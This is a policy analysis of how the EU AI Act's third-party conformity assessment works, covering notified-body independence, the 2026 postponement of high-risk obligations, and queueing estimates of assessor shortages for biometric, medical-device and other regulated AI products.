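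The EU's 2008 template for product laws bars notified bodies from tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments or their results. Article 31 of the AI Act replaces this rule with a general duty to safeguard impartiality. An authority could reasonably refuse to designate a body that paid a bonus for each certificate, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce. Even a ban would not remove the body's own interest in keeping its clients.

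### Remedies and their effect on capacity

Independence rules exclude people with conflicting interests, but they leave the client's choice and payment in place. Other remedies act on these directly, or make leniency riskier:

| Remedy | Effect on honesty | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by an authority | The client can't look for a lenient assessor | Can direct cases to bodies with free staff |
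| Fixed fees from a common fund | The client can't reward a favourable result | Helps if the fee covers the full cost |
| Repeat checks | Careless or false results become riskier | Uses scarce expert hours |
| Liability | A serious failure may cost the body dearly, but years later | May deter small bodies and raise insurance costs |
| Published refusals | A second attempt elsewhere becomes visible | May discourage premature applications |

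Assignment could lower one barrier to new assessors entering the market. A laboratory would be sure of receiving a share of the cases once it was designated, so it could hire specialists with less risk. Large clients could no longer pay to be assessed sooner. The authority would need current information on every body's codes, staff and conflicts of interest, and it should normally keep the same assessor on a product for several years so that a new one doesn't have to learn the product from scratch.

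Assigning assessors without fixing their fees would let them overcharge vendors, who could not go elsewhere. A common fund would solve this and could also make up for the reduced fees that small providers pay, so that a notified body would earn as much from a start-up as from a large company for the same work. If the fund paid too little, however, bodies would leave the market or spend less time on each case, as Gujarat's auditors did.

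Repeat checks take up little capacity if they concentrate on measurable results. If an authority repeats the tests in 20% of cases and each repeat takes 100 hours, the average assessment rises from 300 hours to 320. If the same experts do the repeat tests, a body with 3,000 hours a year completes about nine assessments instead of ten. Universities could do some of this work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and a shared collection of test images that vendors never see would further reduce the hours needed.

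Article 45 of the AI Act already requires notified bodies to inform their notifying authority and one another when they refuse a certificate, but they need not inform the public. A vendor can also avoid this disclosure by withdrawing its application just before a refusal. Medical device law requires notified bodies to report such withdrawals to one another, and the AI Act could add the same requirement with little difficulty.

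Published refusal rates for each notified body would be hard to interpret at first. If a fifth of all applications deserved refusal, an honest body with ten cases would still have an 11% chance of having none to refuse. A low rate might also mean that the body's clients were well prepared. The rates would become useful only after several years, or in combination with repeat checks.

Outside evaluators of general-purpose AI models can be more open about what they find. METR, a nonprofit, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published reports on them.

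Evaluators who have access to a system by agreement with the company can warn the public, which a notified body's confidentiality duties largely prevent it from doing. But they cannot keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate. A notified body also depends on a client to hire it, but the law determines what it must examine.

### Assessments for the AI Office

The new Article 75(1e) is the closest EU law comes to the Gujarat model. It makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, responsible for some third-party assessments before sale, essentially those of the biometric systems described earlier. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the provider applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body.

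If the Commission chooses the body, the provider can no longer look for a lenient one. The article does not say how the Commission should choose, so it could still let providers propose a candidate. The Commission can immediately withdraw the work from an inadequate body, a much faster penalty than a lawsuit. That threat is credible only if another body has the necessary codes and available experts.

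The provider still pays the notified body directly. This matters less when the provider can't choose the body or set the price, and in Gujarat's permanent scheme the plants also pay. But Article 75(1e) sets no fixed fee and requires no repeat checks. The notified body may also hope to win other work from the same company, such as certifying its management system or its medical products. The Commission could limit the provider's influence by publishing a fee scale and asking about other contracts before it assigns a case.

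The AI Office will also supervise these systems after they are on sale. If it finds a serious fault that existed from the start, it will have to question an assessment it was responsible for. Having a separate team repeat some of the tests would reduce that conflict, but the AI Office would need its own biometrics specialists or a contract with a laboratory that had no part in the original assessment.

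## What happens when the law takes effect before the assessors are ready

From 2 December 2027, a face recognition vendor may need a certificate and find no notified body free to assess its system. The AI Act makes no exception for this case. A vendor that sells a new system anyway risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Parliament and Council have extended this rule to small mid-caps.

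If too few assessors are available when the duties take effect, seven outcomes are possible. Several can occur together, and they burden different people.

| Outcome | How it comes about | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Products wait | Providers hold back new products until a notified body can examine them | Patients and users who go without; small firms with little cash |
| The dates move | Parliament and Council amend the law | People exposed to unchecked systems; assessors that hired early |
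| Older products stay exempt | The duties cover only new or significantly changed models | Late entrants; people exposed to older systems |
| An authority grants temporary permission | A regulator lets one system onto its national market before the assessment is complete | Users, if the regulator's own check was too quick; firms whose products aren't urgent |
| Providers assess themselves | Standards become available, or legislators drop the outside assessment | People affected by faults the provider missed; assessors that lose clients |
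| Providers redesign or relabel | A provider changes the product, or only its stated purpose, to avoid the assessment | Nobody, if the change removes the risk; otherwise users, and competitors that paid for an assessment |
| Assessors approve too easily | Authorities designate weak assessors, or assessors rush | People who trust the certificate; stricter assessors |

### Waiting and self-assessment

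A hypothetical start-up that spends €100,000 a month needs €1.2 million to survive a year's wait before its first European sale. An established competitor can keep selling its existing models in the meantime because they are exempt. Delays therefore favour established companies even if notified bodies treat every applicant alike. How much a delay harms patients depends on what the product would replace. They lose little if new stroke software is only slightly better than the software their hospital already uses, and much more if it is the first of its kind.

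Self-assessment would end the wait for biometric vendors, but the Commission can't allow it by emergency measure, because Article 43(6) only lets it move systems from self-assessment to third-party assessment. It would have to adopt common specifications or cite enough standards for vendors to use the existing self-assessment option. Otherwise, Parliament and Council would have to change the law.

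### Redesign, relabelling and easy approval

A redesign can make a product safer. A stadium could replace a system that searches the crowd for banned supporters with gates that compare each season-ticket holder's face with the photo on their card. Point 1 of Annex III doesn't cover this kind of verification, so the vendor avoids the notified body. The system also no longer compares every visitor with a list of banned supporters.

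Relabelling changes only how a component is described. Whether it counts as a safety component depends partly on its intended purpose, which the provider determines, according to a recital of the amendment. A lift maker could therefore describe an AI door sensor as a convenience that saves passengers from pressing a button. This should not work if a faulty sensor would endanger people, but the maker is the first to judge whether it would, and that judgment stands until an authority examines the product.

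Providers of Annex III systems might instead claim the exemption for minor tasks. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement for these providers to register their systems in the EU database. Data protection authorities, doctors and civil society groups opposed the change, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Parliament and Council kept a simplified registration. An authority can therefore search the database for doubtful claims and ask the provider for its written reasoning.

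Easy approval is harder to detect because it increases the numbers of notified bodies and certificates, just as real growth in capacity would. An authority under pressure might designate a body whose specialists have never tested a face recognition system at scale. Only repeat tests or later failures would reveal that approval had been too easy.

### Temporary permission under Article 46

Article 46 of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, lets a market surveillance authority admit a specific high-risk system to its national market for a limited period while the conformity assessment is under way. The authority can do this only in response to a justified request and for exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.

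In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may use a system first and request permission during or after its use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results.

After an earthquake, for example, a rescue agency could use uncertified face recognition to look for missing people. A stadium operator wanting to use it to keep out banned supporters would have a much weaker case, and a vendor's lost sales are not a permitted ground.

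Even with a generous reading of the grounds, Article 46 could not make up for a general shortage of assessors:

- The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It has to do much of a notified body's work, with experts from the same small pool.
- The permission bridges an assessment that is already in progress. A vendor that no notified body will accept may have no assessment to bridge.
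- It covers one system in one country. A vendor that sells in ten member states would need ten permissions.
- The Commission and the other member states have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.
- It does not apply to AI in Section A products, for which only the exceptions in the product laws count. Medical device law, for instance, lets a national authority admit a specific device in the interest of public health or patient safety.

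In member states that have not yet appointed a market surveillance authority, there is also nobody to ask.

### The Commission's reasons for delay

With so little room for exceptions, the EU changed the dates instead. The Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The introduction to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists the problems that its consultations had revealed:

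- **Standards:** harmonised standards were missing, as were guidance and other compliance tools.
- **Authorities:** member states were late in designating national competent authorities.
- **Assessors:** the designation of conformity assessment bodies was also late.

The recital that justifies the new dates mentions only standards, with the related guidance, and authorities again. In another recital, the proposal lists assessment arrangements as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected. Parliament and Council kept this division in the final law. The shortage of assessors supported the general case for reform, but the legislators did not give it as a separate reason for moving the dates. They may have seen it as a consequence of the missing authorities.

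The Commission proposed only procedural help for assessors: the single application, the designation codes, and guidelines on the competence they need and how to become designated.

The Commission published no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for the dates, because the Commission, Parliament and Council later considered two quite different ways of setting them. According to Niestadt, the Commission did estimate that the later timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The estimate covers only administrative costs, so it leaves out any harm from systems that enter the market without the new checks.

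### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The Commission first wanted the start date of the rules to depend on a decision it would issue confirming that adequate support for compliance was available, such as standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to AI in regulated products 12 months after it. If no decision came in time, they would apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

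All the Commission's examples of support were documents, so it could have declared the support ready when no notified body was ready. This would have affected a maker of stroke software, which needs a notified body even if it follows the standards. A biometric vendor able to follow finished standards would not have needed one.

Assessors would also have found it difficult to plan around a conditional start. A testing company might have had only six months' notice of when its biometric clients would need certificates, too little time to recruit specialists and obtain accreditation and designation. *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), a commentary from SCL, a British society for technology law, warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex.

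Business groups disagreed about how to set the date the rules would start. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the date linked to standards and guidance. Telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates and proposed the two that became law.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text of 12 February, replaced the mechanism with fixed dates by making the Commission's latest possible dates the starting dates. The Council adopted this position on 13 March, and Parliament's two responsible committees followed five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

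Fixed dates moved the risk of late standards from assessors to providers. Assessors now know when demand should begin, but providers must comply even if the standards are not ready. Under a recital, the Commission should have the support in place "in due time", but the rule on dates makes no exception if it doesn't.

By the spring of 2026 little time was left, because the high-risk rules would start on 2 August unless the amendment took effect first. The negotiators had expected to agree in late April, but a dispute about the regulated products in Annex I delayed them, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*. They reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the final adoption to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in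 the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

### Industry, certifiers, campaigners and scholars

Industry groups mostly welcomed the delay and often wanted a longer one. In October 2025, the European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025) asked for at least 12 to 24 extra months. It argued that start-ups need at least a year to implement standards after they become available, and that applying the AI Act in already regulated sectors would strain notified bodies. On that one-year estimate, a biometric vendor that hopes to avoid a notified body would still miss the new date. If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, the vendor would finish implementing it in April 2028 at best, more than four months after its duties begin.

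*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks legislators to settle the dates first and then review the substance of the Act. The April dispute gives this proposal some support, because an argument about which products the Act should cover nearly left companies with a deadline that almost every legislator wanted to move. But for many companies, "simplification" meant permanently lighter duties, so the pause was also a way to gain time to argue for them.

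Hanane Taidi, who heads the certifiers' association TIC Council, blamed governments. She told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline and that assessors could not become notified bodies until the national structures existed. Certifiers profit from compulsory assessment, but her legal point is correct. Caroli, who does not have that commercial interest, similarly argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act can apply without standards, because they are voluntary, but can't work without national enforcement structures.

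For biometrics the two delays make each other worse, since one raises the demand for notified bodies and the other holds back the supply.

Civil society organisations objected to reopening the law at all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have supported the existing Act with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) sets out the criticism that the changes weaken human rights protections and put companies' interests first. The consumer organisation BEUC also opposed the delay. More resources would have addressed the shortage of assessors more directly than a delay, but by November 2025 it was probably too late for extra resources to produce enough assessors by August 2026. The campaigners' case is therefore stronger as a criticism of what governments failed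 to do in 2024 and 2025 than as an argument against the delay.

Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe considered the longer timetable reasonable, while the researcher Kamrul Faisal criticised it as part of a weakening of safeguards. A commentary published on the European law website Jean Monnet Saar objected to the piecemeal method and described the technical changes as hard even for specialists to interpret.

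In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay gave more time but did not fix the Act. She considers the original rules excessive and thinks the main problems are in the Act's design. One set of standards has to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and assessments under the AI Act have to fit with those under other laws. The amendment lets one notified body handle both assessments, but this helps only if enough bodies are competent in both fields, and they remain scarce. A start-up that doesn't know which procedures apply to its product may stay uncertain for longer. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with it.

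This criticism is most convincing about assessors, because an extra 16 months will not add any unless someone uses the time to train and designate them. It is less convincing about standards, which do need time. The first harmonised standard took effect six weeks after Raposo's article appeared. The amendment also made changes beyond the dates, such as settling which procedure applies when a product law and Annex III both cover a system.

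### Does delay weaken the incentive to build capacity?

If a testing company hired two biometrics specialists in time for the original date, at €10,000 a month each, a 16-month postponement would cost it €320,000 in pay before the first compulsory assessment, unless it found them other work. At the rates assumed earlier, that is more than the specialists could earn in fees in eight fully booked months. A competitor that hired nobody would lose nothing, which gives both companies a reason to delay hiring before the next deadline.

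The medical device extensions did not stop new notified bodies from entering the market, so postponement doesn't always prevent investment. But most device certifiers already had clients who paid them for other work. A new face recognition laboratory has no such income, so it is more vulnerable to a delay. It also can't gain experience if providers put off their applications in the hope of another extension.

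Opponents of a firm date argue that it would keep useful products off the market. Under the original date of August 2026, a shortage of assessors could have kept only new or significantly changed biometric systems off the market, because the duties for AI in regulated products were not due until a year later. If the shortage had been the only problem, Parliament and Council could have postponed the outside assessment of biometric systems and left the other dates alone. The case for delaying everything else depended on the missing standards, guidance and authorities.

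The balance also differs between products. Stroke software already needs a certificate under medical device law, so postponing the AI duties leaves many checks in place, while blocking the software could deprive patients of a better diagnosis. Stadium face recognition has no comparable certificate. Data protection law applies to it but doesn't require an outside assessor to test its error rates before sale. Delay therefore removes more protection for biometrics than for medical devices, but biometrics is also where new assessors are hardest to find.

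Limiting an extension to providers that apply to a notified body by a set date, as the 2023 extension for medical devices did, would preserve more of the incentive. The rush of applications under that extension at least showed notified bodies how much work was coming. For biometrics, an application deadline would be fair only once some notified body had the right codes. Until then, the extension might instead require providers to publish test results or take part in a trial assessment.

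The 2026 amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another delay for biometric systems by late March 2027, before it is likely to have cited the cybersecurity standard. But a bill that changes little besides dates can move much faster. The 2023 medical device extension took about ten weeks, which would allow a proposal as late as September 2027. A company deciding whether to hire specialists can't rule out another postponement until September 2027, when it will be too late to start hiring.

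## Estimating European capacity for 2027 and 2028

A simple queueing model can roughly estimate how long providers may wait for a notified body. Most of its inputs are uncertain for AI, so it is more useful for identifying which ones matter than for predicting an exact wait.

### The model

The model covers one year at a time, starting on the day the duties begin:

*B*₁ = max(0, *B*₀ + *A* − *T*), where *T* = *N* × *r* × *s*

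| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *B*₀, *B*₁ | Backlog at the start and end of the year |
| *A* | Applications received during the year |
| *T* | Throughput during the year |
| *N* | Authorised bodies with the right codes and staff |
| *r* | Assessments each body can complete in a full year |
| *s* | Share of the year in which the bodies can issue certificates |
| *L* | Lag in months between a body's application for designation and its first certificate |
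| *d* | Months between that application and the start of the duties |
| *W* | Expected waiting time in years |

The lag determines *s*, which equals 1 − (*L* − *d*) ÷ 12, limited to the range 0 to 1. If a body applies nine months before the duties begin and needs 18 months to issue its first certificate, it can work on the queue only in the last three months of the year, so *s* is 0.25.

The expected wait is the remaining backlog divided by what the bodies can complete in a full year, *W* = *B*₁ ÷ (*N* × *r*). A backlog of zero means the bodies have spare capacity, although each assessment still takes months.

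The model assumes that all cases are alike and that any assessment body can take them. In practice, a vendor of emotion recognition systems can't use a body authorised only for remote identification, so some providers will wait longer than the average.

### A test on medical devices

In October 2022, the backlog under the MDR was 6,130, counted as applications filed minus certificates issued. Manufacturers had filed 1,932 applications since April, and the number under review had grown by 20%, according to MedTech Dive. The 36 designated bodies had issued 921 certificates in the same six months, a rate of 51 per body per year. The table compares a projection that holds the filing and issuing rates constant with the survey results of the Austrian National Public Health Institute.

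| | October 2022 | October 2025, projected | October 2025, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, running total | 8,120 | 19,712 | 33,107 |
| Certificates, running total | 1,990 | 7,516 | 17,507 |
| Backlog | 6,130 | 12,196 | 15,600 |
| Certificates per year | 1,842 | 1,842 | 7,010 |
| Expected wait | 40 months | 79 months | 27 months |

Manufacturers filed 2.2 times as many new applications as projected, and the bodies issued 2.8 times as many new certificates. These errors partly cancelled out in the projected backlog, which was only 22% too low, but the projected wait was three times too long.

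Output per body rose from 51 certificates a year to about 137, although reissued certificates and counting errors inflate the second figure. Applications surged before the May 2024 deadline set by the 2023 extension.

The forecast helped bring about that extension. In January 2023 the European Commission justified its proposal partly with the notified bodies' estimate that, at their current rate, they would have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024. They reached that number around the end of February. The bodies also thought they could move all the old certificates to the new regulation by December 2027, which now looks optimistic. In December 2025, 22 of 52 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished the move.

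Designation, by contrast, took longer than forecast. In RAPS's *Notified bodies disclose re-designation intentions*, the society's director, Paul Brooks, expected designation under the MDR to take six to nine months. By December 2021 the average was 842 days, or almost 28 months. In January 2023 another 26 applications were pending, but three years later the number of designated bodies had grown by only 16.

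If AI follows the same pattern, the first bodies will start late and then increase their output faster than their early results suggest. The model is also better at comparing queues than at predicting a particular wait. Its estimate of 27 months for October 2025 is well above the 13 to 18 months that the median body reported, partly because the backlog includes withdrawn applications and requests to change existing certificates.

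### How many bodies will seek designation

The bodies designated under the EU's medical device laws are the best-documented pool of potential AI assessors. In December 2025, 52 bodies were designated under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. Eighteen held both designations, so there were 53 organisations in total.

Under the IVDR, an announced application was a poor guide to capacity in the next two years. In January 2019, Team-NB (2019) published the plans of 35 notified bodies. Twelve were already in the designation process, and at least 15 did not intend to apply. Four bodies were designated at the end of 2020, and the number did not reach 12 until the end of 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025).

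Applied to today's 53 device bodies, the same proportions give three values for *N*:

- 6 bodies, if as few are ready as were designated under the IVDR after two years (4 of 35);
- 18 bodies, if everyone then in the process counts (12 of 35);
- 30 bodies, if everyone who had not ruled out applying counts (20 of 35).

The comparison is imperfect because diagnostics was a specialised market that many certifiers could ignore, while a device body that refuses AI products may lose existing clients. But the proposal to move medical devices out of Section A gives these bodies a reason to wait.

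NANDO has a separate list for each of the other nine Section A laws, which cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment and gas appliances. For these products, the estimate uses an assumed number of bodies with AI staff as *N*, rather than the sum of the lists. The sum would count a company that certifies both lifts and toys twice, and it would include many bodies that have nobody who can test a neural network.

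### Biometric systems from December 2027

In the estimates below, "low", "middle" and "high" refer to the length of the queue. The ranges are wide because the device projection's estimate of applications was off by more than a factor of two.

For biometrics, every input is an assumption made for this estimate:

- **Demand:** Vendors launch or significantly change 60 products a year in the low and middle cases and 120 in the high case. In the low case, finished standards let half of them avoid a notified body.
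- **Starting backlog:** Notified bodies have 10, 30 or 60 undecided applications when the duties begin.
- **Bodies:** Eight, four or two bodies seek designation for biometrics, and all apply in early March 2027.
- **Output:** Each body completes ten assessments a year, as in the earlier example of two experts and 300 hours per case.
- **Lag:** The first certificate follows 12, 18 or 24 months after the application for designation. Even the longest lag is shorter than the average time for MDR designation alone.

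| Case | Backlog after one year | Full-year throughput | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 + 30 − (8 × 10 × 0.75) is below zero, so 0 | 80 | No queue |
| Middle | 30 + 60 − (4 × 10 × 0.25) = 80 | 40 | 24 months |
| High | 60 + 120 − (2 × 10 × 0) = 180 | 20 | 9 years |

Faced with a nine-year wait, vendors would give up on the European market or switch to self-assessment once the standards were ready, or legislators would step in. The high case means that the system has failed, and the exact length of the wait matters little.

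In the middle case, the backlog grows from 80 to 100 in the second year because four bodies complete 40 assessments while 60 applications arrive. Europe would need six such bodies to keep the backlog from growing.

Notified bodies have little time left to train new staff. Training one person takes 12 to 18 months, according to a Team-NB statement quoted by RAPS. The statement concerns medical devices, but if training for biometrics takes as long, someone would have to start by 2 December 2026 to be ready on 2 December 2027.

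The AI Office will also be recruiting. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission estimated that the office's new supervisory tasks and testing sandbox would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed internally. Some of these staff could come from the same labour market that notified bodies hire from, though they would not replace those bodies.

### AI in medical devices from August 2028

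The 53 device bodies had about 15,000 clients at the end of 2025: 13,619 under the MDR and 1,380 under the IVDR, with some counted more than once. The three cases assume that 1, 2 or 4% of these clients apply with a new or significantly changed AI product in the first year. That gives 150, 300 or 600 applications, on top of an assumed starting backlog of 50, 100 or 200.

Output varies so much between notified bodies that the average is misleading. By the end of 2024, Team-NB's members had issued an average of 275 certificates each, but the median was 31. During 2025, the average rose by about 126 and the median by 37. The estimate therefore assumes that the six largest bodies each complete 40 AI assessments a year and the others complete 10 each. The average *r* is then 40 with 6 bodies, 20 with 18 and 16 with 30.

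The bodies are assumed to apply for AI Act designation on the last permitted day, 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Their lag is 6, 12 or 15 months. The 6-month lag is possible only if authorities accept the bodies' existing notifications as proof of AI competence, so that the bodies can start assessing before designation.

| Case | Backlog after one year | Full-year throughput | Expected wait |
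|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 + 150 − (30 × 16 × 1) is below zero, so 0 | 480 | No queue |
| Middle | 100 + 300 − (18 × 20 × 0.5) = 220 | 360 | 7 months |
| High | 200 + 600 − (6 × 40 × 0.25) = 740 | 240 | 37 months |

In the middle case, the backlog shrinks to 160 in the second year because the bodies can then complete assessments faster than applications arrive. Most of this backlog comes from a late start, whereas the biometric backlog comes from a lasting shortage of assessors.

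Device bodies also have room for more work. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 MDR bodies accepted new clients, and the same number said manufacturers were asking to submit documentation later than planned. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 4,897 full-time-equivalent staff in conformity assessment. The number of contractors had fallen by 11% in six months, but the number of employees had grown by 4%, so the 2025 cuts may already have been ending.

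Even if the AI part of each assessment took 300 hours, the middle case would require only 72 full-time specialists, or 1.5% of that workforce. The difficulty is finding 72 people who can examine a diagnostic model and placing them where the clients are. The bodies would need to hire them between February and August 2027 to have them trained by August 2028.

That hiring may not happen on its own. According to RAPS, Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until the vote on the revised device laws and warns that some notified bodies may close.

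### AI in other regulated products from August 2028

Lifts, toys and the other seven product groups are the hardest to estimate because it is unclear how many of their AI features count as safety components and whether toy and boat makers can use the disputed opt-out.

All the inputs are again assumptions made for this estimate. Manufacturers file 40, 80 or 160 applications in the first year, and 10, 20 or 40 are already waiting. Twelve, six or three bodies have suitable AI staff, and each completes ten assessments a year. They apply for designation in late January 2028, with a lag of 9, 12 or 18 months.

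| Case | Backlog after one year | Full-year throughput | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 + 40 − (12 × 10 × 0.75) is below zero, so 0 | 120 | No queue |
| Middle | 20 + 80 − (6 × 10 × 0.5) = 70 | 60 | 14 months |
| High | 40 + 160 − (3 × 10 × 0) = 200 | 30 | 80 months |

Averages are even less informative here than for biometrics. If five of the six bodies in the middle case specialise in radio equipment and pressure vessels, only one is available to assess a lift maker's system.

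### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time from its middle value to its low and high values. For medical devices, *r* changes along with *N* because the largest bodies come first.

| Input changed | Biometrics (middle: 24 months) | Medical devices (middle: 7 months) | Other products (middle: 14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bodies | 11 to 51 | 4 to 14 | 4 to 34 |
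| Applications | 15 to 42 | 2 to 17 | 6 to 30 |
| Starting backlog | 18 to 33 | 6 to 11 | 12 to 18 |
| Lag | 18 to 27 | 1 to 10 | 11 to 20 |

For biometrics and the other products, the number of bodies matters most. Going from four biometric bodies to eight cuts the wait by more than half. Doubling each body's output would have the same effect, and could come from hiring or from standards that reduce the hours per case. A few well-staffed laboratories would therefore serve vendors as well as many small ones.

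Harmonised standards could affect the biometrics estimate more than any other factor. The low case assumes that only half of new applicants can avoid a notified body. If the Commission cited the full set of standards before December 2027 and every vendor followed it, no vendor would be waiting for a compulsory assessment, even if no assessors had been authorised.

For medical devices, demand has the largest effect. The lag also has a larger proportional effect on the wait than it does for biometrics, because the device bodies can catch up quickly once they start.

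In the model, postponing the biometric duties by another year would cut the middle-case wait from 24 months to 15 if the four bodies still applied in March 2027, because they would be issuing certificates from the day the duties began. If they also delayed their applications by a year, the wait would stay at 24 months.

#### If medical devices leave Section A

Moving both device laws to Section B would reduce Europe's total workload under the AI Act more than any other single change considered here. In the middle cases, applications across the three groups would fall from 440 to 140 a year, and the combined backlog after the first year would fall from 370 to 150.

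The reduction would not automatically shorten the other two queues. A face recognition vendor would still wait 24 months. Some device specialists in image processing might switch to biometrics, but they would need to learn the field and their employers would need new codes. If the bodies had expected the move and so never hired those specialists, there would be nobody to transfer.

### Published forecasts

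In October 2025, *Euro Roundup* reported that Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, had told the Commission that a shortage of these bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025). The warning, as reported, includes no number of bodies or length of delay, so it can't be checked directly against the scenarios. It is broadly consistent with the middle case for medical devices, in which manufacturers wait seven months.

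Team-NB's members stand to benefit from the remedies they proposed. They asked the Commission to use the existing frameworks for appointing notified bodies and to consider compensating them for rising costs. If using the existing frameworks shortened the lag for device bodies from 12 months to six, the middle-case wait in the model would fall from seven months to about one. But authorities might accept experience with medical devices as proof of competence in AI.

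Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the availability of authorities and harmonised standards among the conditions for smooth assessments. The explanatory introduction to the Commission's November 2025 proposal mentions the same delays but does not forecast capacity.

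These warnings concern designation, which affects *N* and *L* in the model, more than whether manufacturers will apply early enough. After the 2023 device extension, Al-Faruque (2024), in *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach*, reported that capacity had risen significantly but some manufacturers had yet to move their products to the new rules. A similar delay by AI providers would leave the first assessors short of work before the deadline and overloaded after it.

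### Dates to watch

Several events in the next 14 months will show which case is becoming more likely:

| Date | Event | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Parliament's expected vote on the device laws | Support for moving devices to Section B would make it more likely that the device queue disappears, though the Council must also agree |
| Mid-April 2027 | Possible citation of the cybersecurity standard | A delay would make the low case for biometrics less likely; citation helps vendors avoid a notified body only if the other standards follow |
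| 19 May 2027 | Last day to notify an accredited biometric assessor that needs six months for its first case | If none has been notified, certificates by 2 December would require a faster first assessment |
| Late spring 2027 | Team-NB's next annual survey, if it keeps to its usual schedule | Another fall in staff would point towards the high case for devices |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to limit AI requirements that product laws already cover | Broad limits would reduce the hours per case and raise *r* for regulated products |
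| September 2027 | Last realistic month to propose a quick postponement | A proposal would move the start date and might lead assessors to put off hiring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for product-law bodies to apply for AI Act designation | About 18 applications from device bodies would fit the middle case, and about six the high case |
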